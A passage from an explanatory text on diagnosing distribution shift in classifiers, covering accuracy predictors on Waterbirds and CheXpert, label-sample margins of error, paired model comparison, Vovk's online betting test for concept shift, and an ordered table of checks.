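| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Only ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The predictors still worked on NICO++ despite large changes in the background. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because $P(y \mid x)$ changes relatively little there. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the background that models learned to associate with landbirds appears behind every waterbird. Models can then be confidently wrong and still agree with one another.

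The last two test sets also contain only one class each, so the class proportions changed as much as possible. To check whether this explained the failures, Yu and colleagues tested five predictors on single classes of PACS, where the picture style changes. The correlations stayed high for four of the five, which supports their view that misleading cues were the main problem. COTT was not among the five, and its strongly negative correlations may instead come from its use of the source class proportions, which were badly wrong for these test sets.

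### What a few labels can show

A random sample of labelled examples from the new setting can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ such examples, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 11 points with 50 labels, 5.5 points with 200, and 2.8 points with 800. Ten labels are usually enough to detect a completely reversed labelling rule, because a model that is right 10% of the time has only a 0.16% chance of getting five or more of them right.

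Labels can also distinguish kinds of shift that look the same without them. In the example with shadows on X-rays, label-proportion shift implies about 20 ill patients in a sample of 200, and covariate shift implies about 70. If the sample contains about 20, the next step is to check whether the model's recalls have stayed the same. That is harder, because with 20 ill patients, a recall estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

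A labelled sample is also a check on predictions from unlabelled data. If the agreement line predicts 88% accuracy and the sample gives 80%, plus or minus 5.5 points, the prediction is probably wrong. A new labelling rule, an unrecorded variable or a shared misleading cue could explain the difference.

Small groups need separate attention because a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a second classifier to tell new data from old, then labelling the examples it most confidently identifies as new. They found that this gave a good idea of whether a shift was harmful and needed far fewer labels than the full sample would. But these examples are not a random sample, so accuracy on them can differ from overall accuracy. The method also does not help find familiar inputs whose correct labels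 have changed.

### Comparing two models on the same examples

Choosing between two models takes fewer labels than measuring either one's accuracy precisely, provided both answer the same examples. Suppose model A is right on 160 of 200 examples and model B on 172. If B alone is right on 18 examples and A alone on 6, B leads by 6 points. Let $b$ and $c$ be the shares on which only B and only A are right. The standard error of the lead is

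$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 0.09$ and $c = 0.03$, the 95% margin is 4.7 points, so B is probably better. If each model had answered a different sample of 200, the margin would be 7.3 points and the result would be inconclusive. The paired comparison is more precise because models tend to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't affect the difference.

In a task with two classes, the developer needs labels only for the 24 examples on which the models disagree, because on the other 176 both are right or both are wrong. If the developer instead labelled 200 disagreements from a pool of about 1,670 unlabelled examples, the margin would shrink to about 1.6 points. This would show which model is better in the new setting, but not whether either is accurate enough to use.

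### Testing as labels arrive

Labels often arrive one at a time, for example as doctors confirm diagnoses during a trial. A developer who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every label will eventually get a false alarm. Vovk (2020) avoids this in *Testing for concept shift online* by turning the test into a series of bets.

The test ranks how unusual each new example looks among all examples so far with the same label. If each class still looks the same, this rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Starting with a capital of 1, the developer uses the ranks to bet against that pattern at fair odds. If no class has changed, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the developer checks it.

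A simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the rank is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. Without a shift, the average factor is 1. If a shift puts 80% of the ranks below 0.5, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 25 labelled examples.

A second series of bets gives every example of a class the same score, so it responds to changes in class frequencies. On 9,298 handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, the first series reached a capital of about $10^{10}$ and the second more than $10^{18}$, which is strong evidence of both kinds of change.

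Vovk calls the first kind concept shift but defines it as a change in what each class looks like, $P(x \mid y)$. New handwriting, a new scanner or a new labelling rule could each cause it. So the test can distinguish a change in label proportions alone from other changes, but it can't identify which other change occurred.

### Knowing how the data arise

Knowing how people collect and label the data can rule out explanations that fit the numbers equally well. If the new hospital in the X-ray example screens healthy people, a lower share of ill patients is a more plausible explanation than a new mix of X-rays with the same risk of illness for any given X-ray. If illness causes the shadow, that also favors the first explanation. Such knowledge can even predict a shift before any new data exist, as with the chest tubes that appear on X-rays only after doctors have diagnosed a collapsed lung.

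Developers can test for a new labelling convention by asking the current annotators to relabel some old examples. Because the inputs are the same, any difference must come from the annotators or their instructions. Some disagreement is normal, so it is useful to compare it with how often the original annotators disagreed among themselves. This test doesn't work for outcomes that nobody assigns, such as income or survival, because unrecorded variables can change them.

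### An order of checks

The table starts with checks that need no new data. Its exclusions are statistical, and small changes can escape every check.

| Check | Result | What it makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the records of collection and labelling | Same instructions, and no model helped select examples | A new official labelling rule and adversarial filtering | Annotators who apply the old rule differently, and unrecorded variables |
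| Ask current annotators to relabel old examples | No more disagreement than before | A widespread change in labelling habits | Changed outcomes that nobody assigns |
| Test a large unlabelled sample for changed inputs | No difference | Large changes in inputs, cues or class proportions | Any concept shift that leaves the inputs alone |
| Compare agreement between varied neural networks | A close line | Input changes that affect the networks very differently | Concept shift, and a misleading cue that the networks share |
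| Label 200 random new examples | Accuracy close to ID accuracy | A large overall loss from any kind of shift | Losses of a few points, and large losses in small groups |
| Compare recalls within each class | A clear difference from the source data | A pure label-proportion shift | Changed inputs within classes, or concept shift |
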